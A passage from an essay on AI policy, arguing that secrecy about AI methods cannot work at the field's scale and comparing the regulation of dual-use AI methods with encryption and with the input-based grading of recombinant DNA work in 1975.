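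Szilard's informal secrecy was possible because few physicists were working on chain reactions and many of them knew one another. AI research is already too large for that. Even if relatively few people can improve the most advanced models, a competent engineer anywhere can try out a published method. Abiri also points out that confidentiality agreements don't stop researchers from taking general know-how to their next job. He reports that on one popular leaderboard, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The leaderboard records which answers users prefer, not which methods spread, but the narrowing suggests that a secret technique wouldn't keep a company ahead for long.

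The hardest part of regulating a method is separating its harmful uses from its harmless ones. In this respect, AI methods most resemble encryption, where the same algorithm protects a bank transfer and a criminal's messages. An official who had to grade the attention formula itself would have no basis for doing so.

Biologists in 1975 had the same difficulty with recombinant DNA, and got around it by grading what went into each experiment. A similar approach could work for parts of AI. A transformer trained on crystal structures and one trained on the genomes of human viruses share a method, but a regulator can tell from the training data which deserves more care. This doesn't work for a model trained on much of the internet, because its data contains a little of almost everything.
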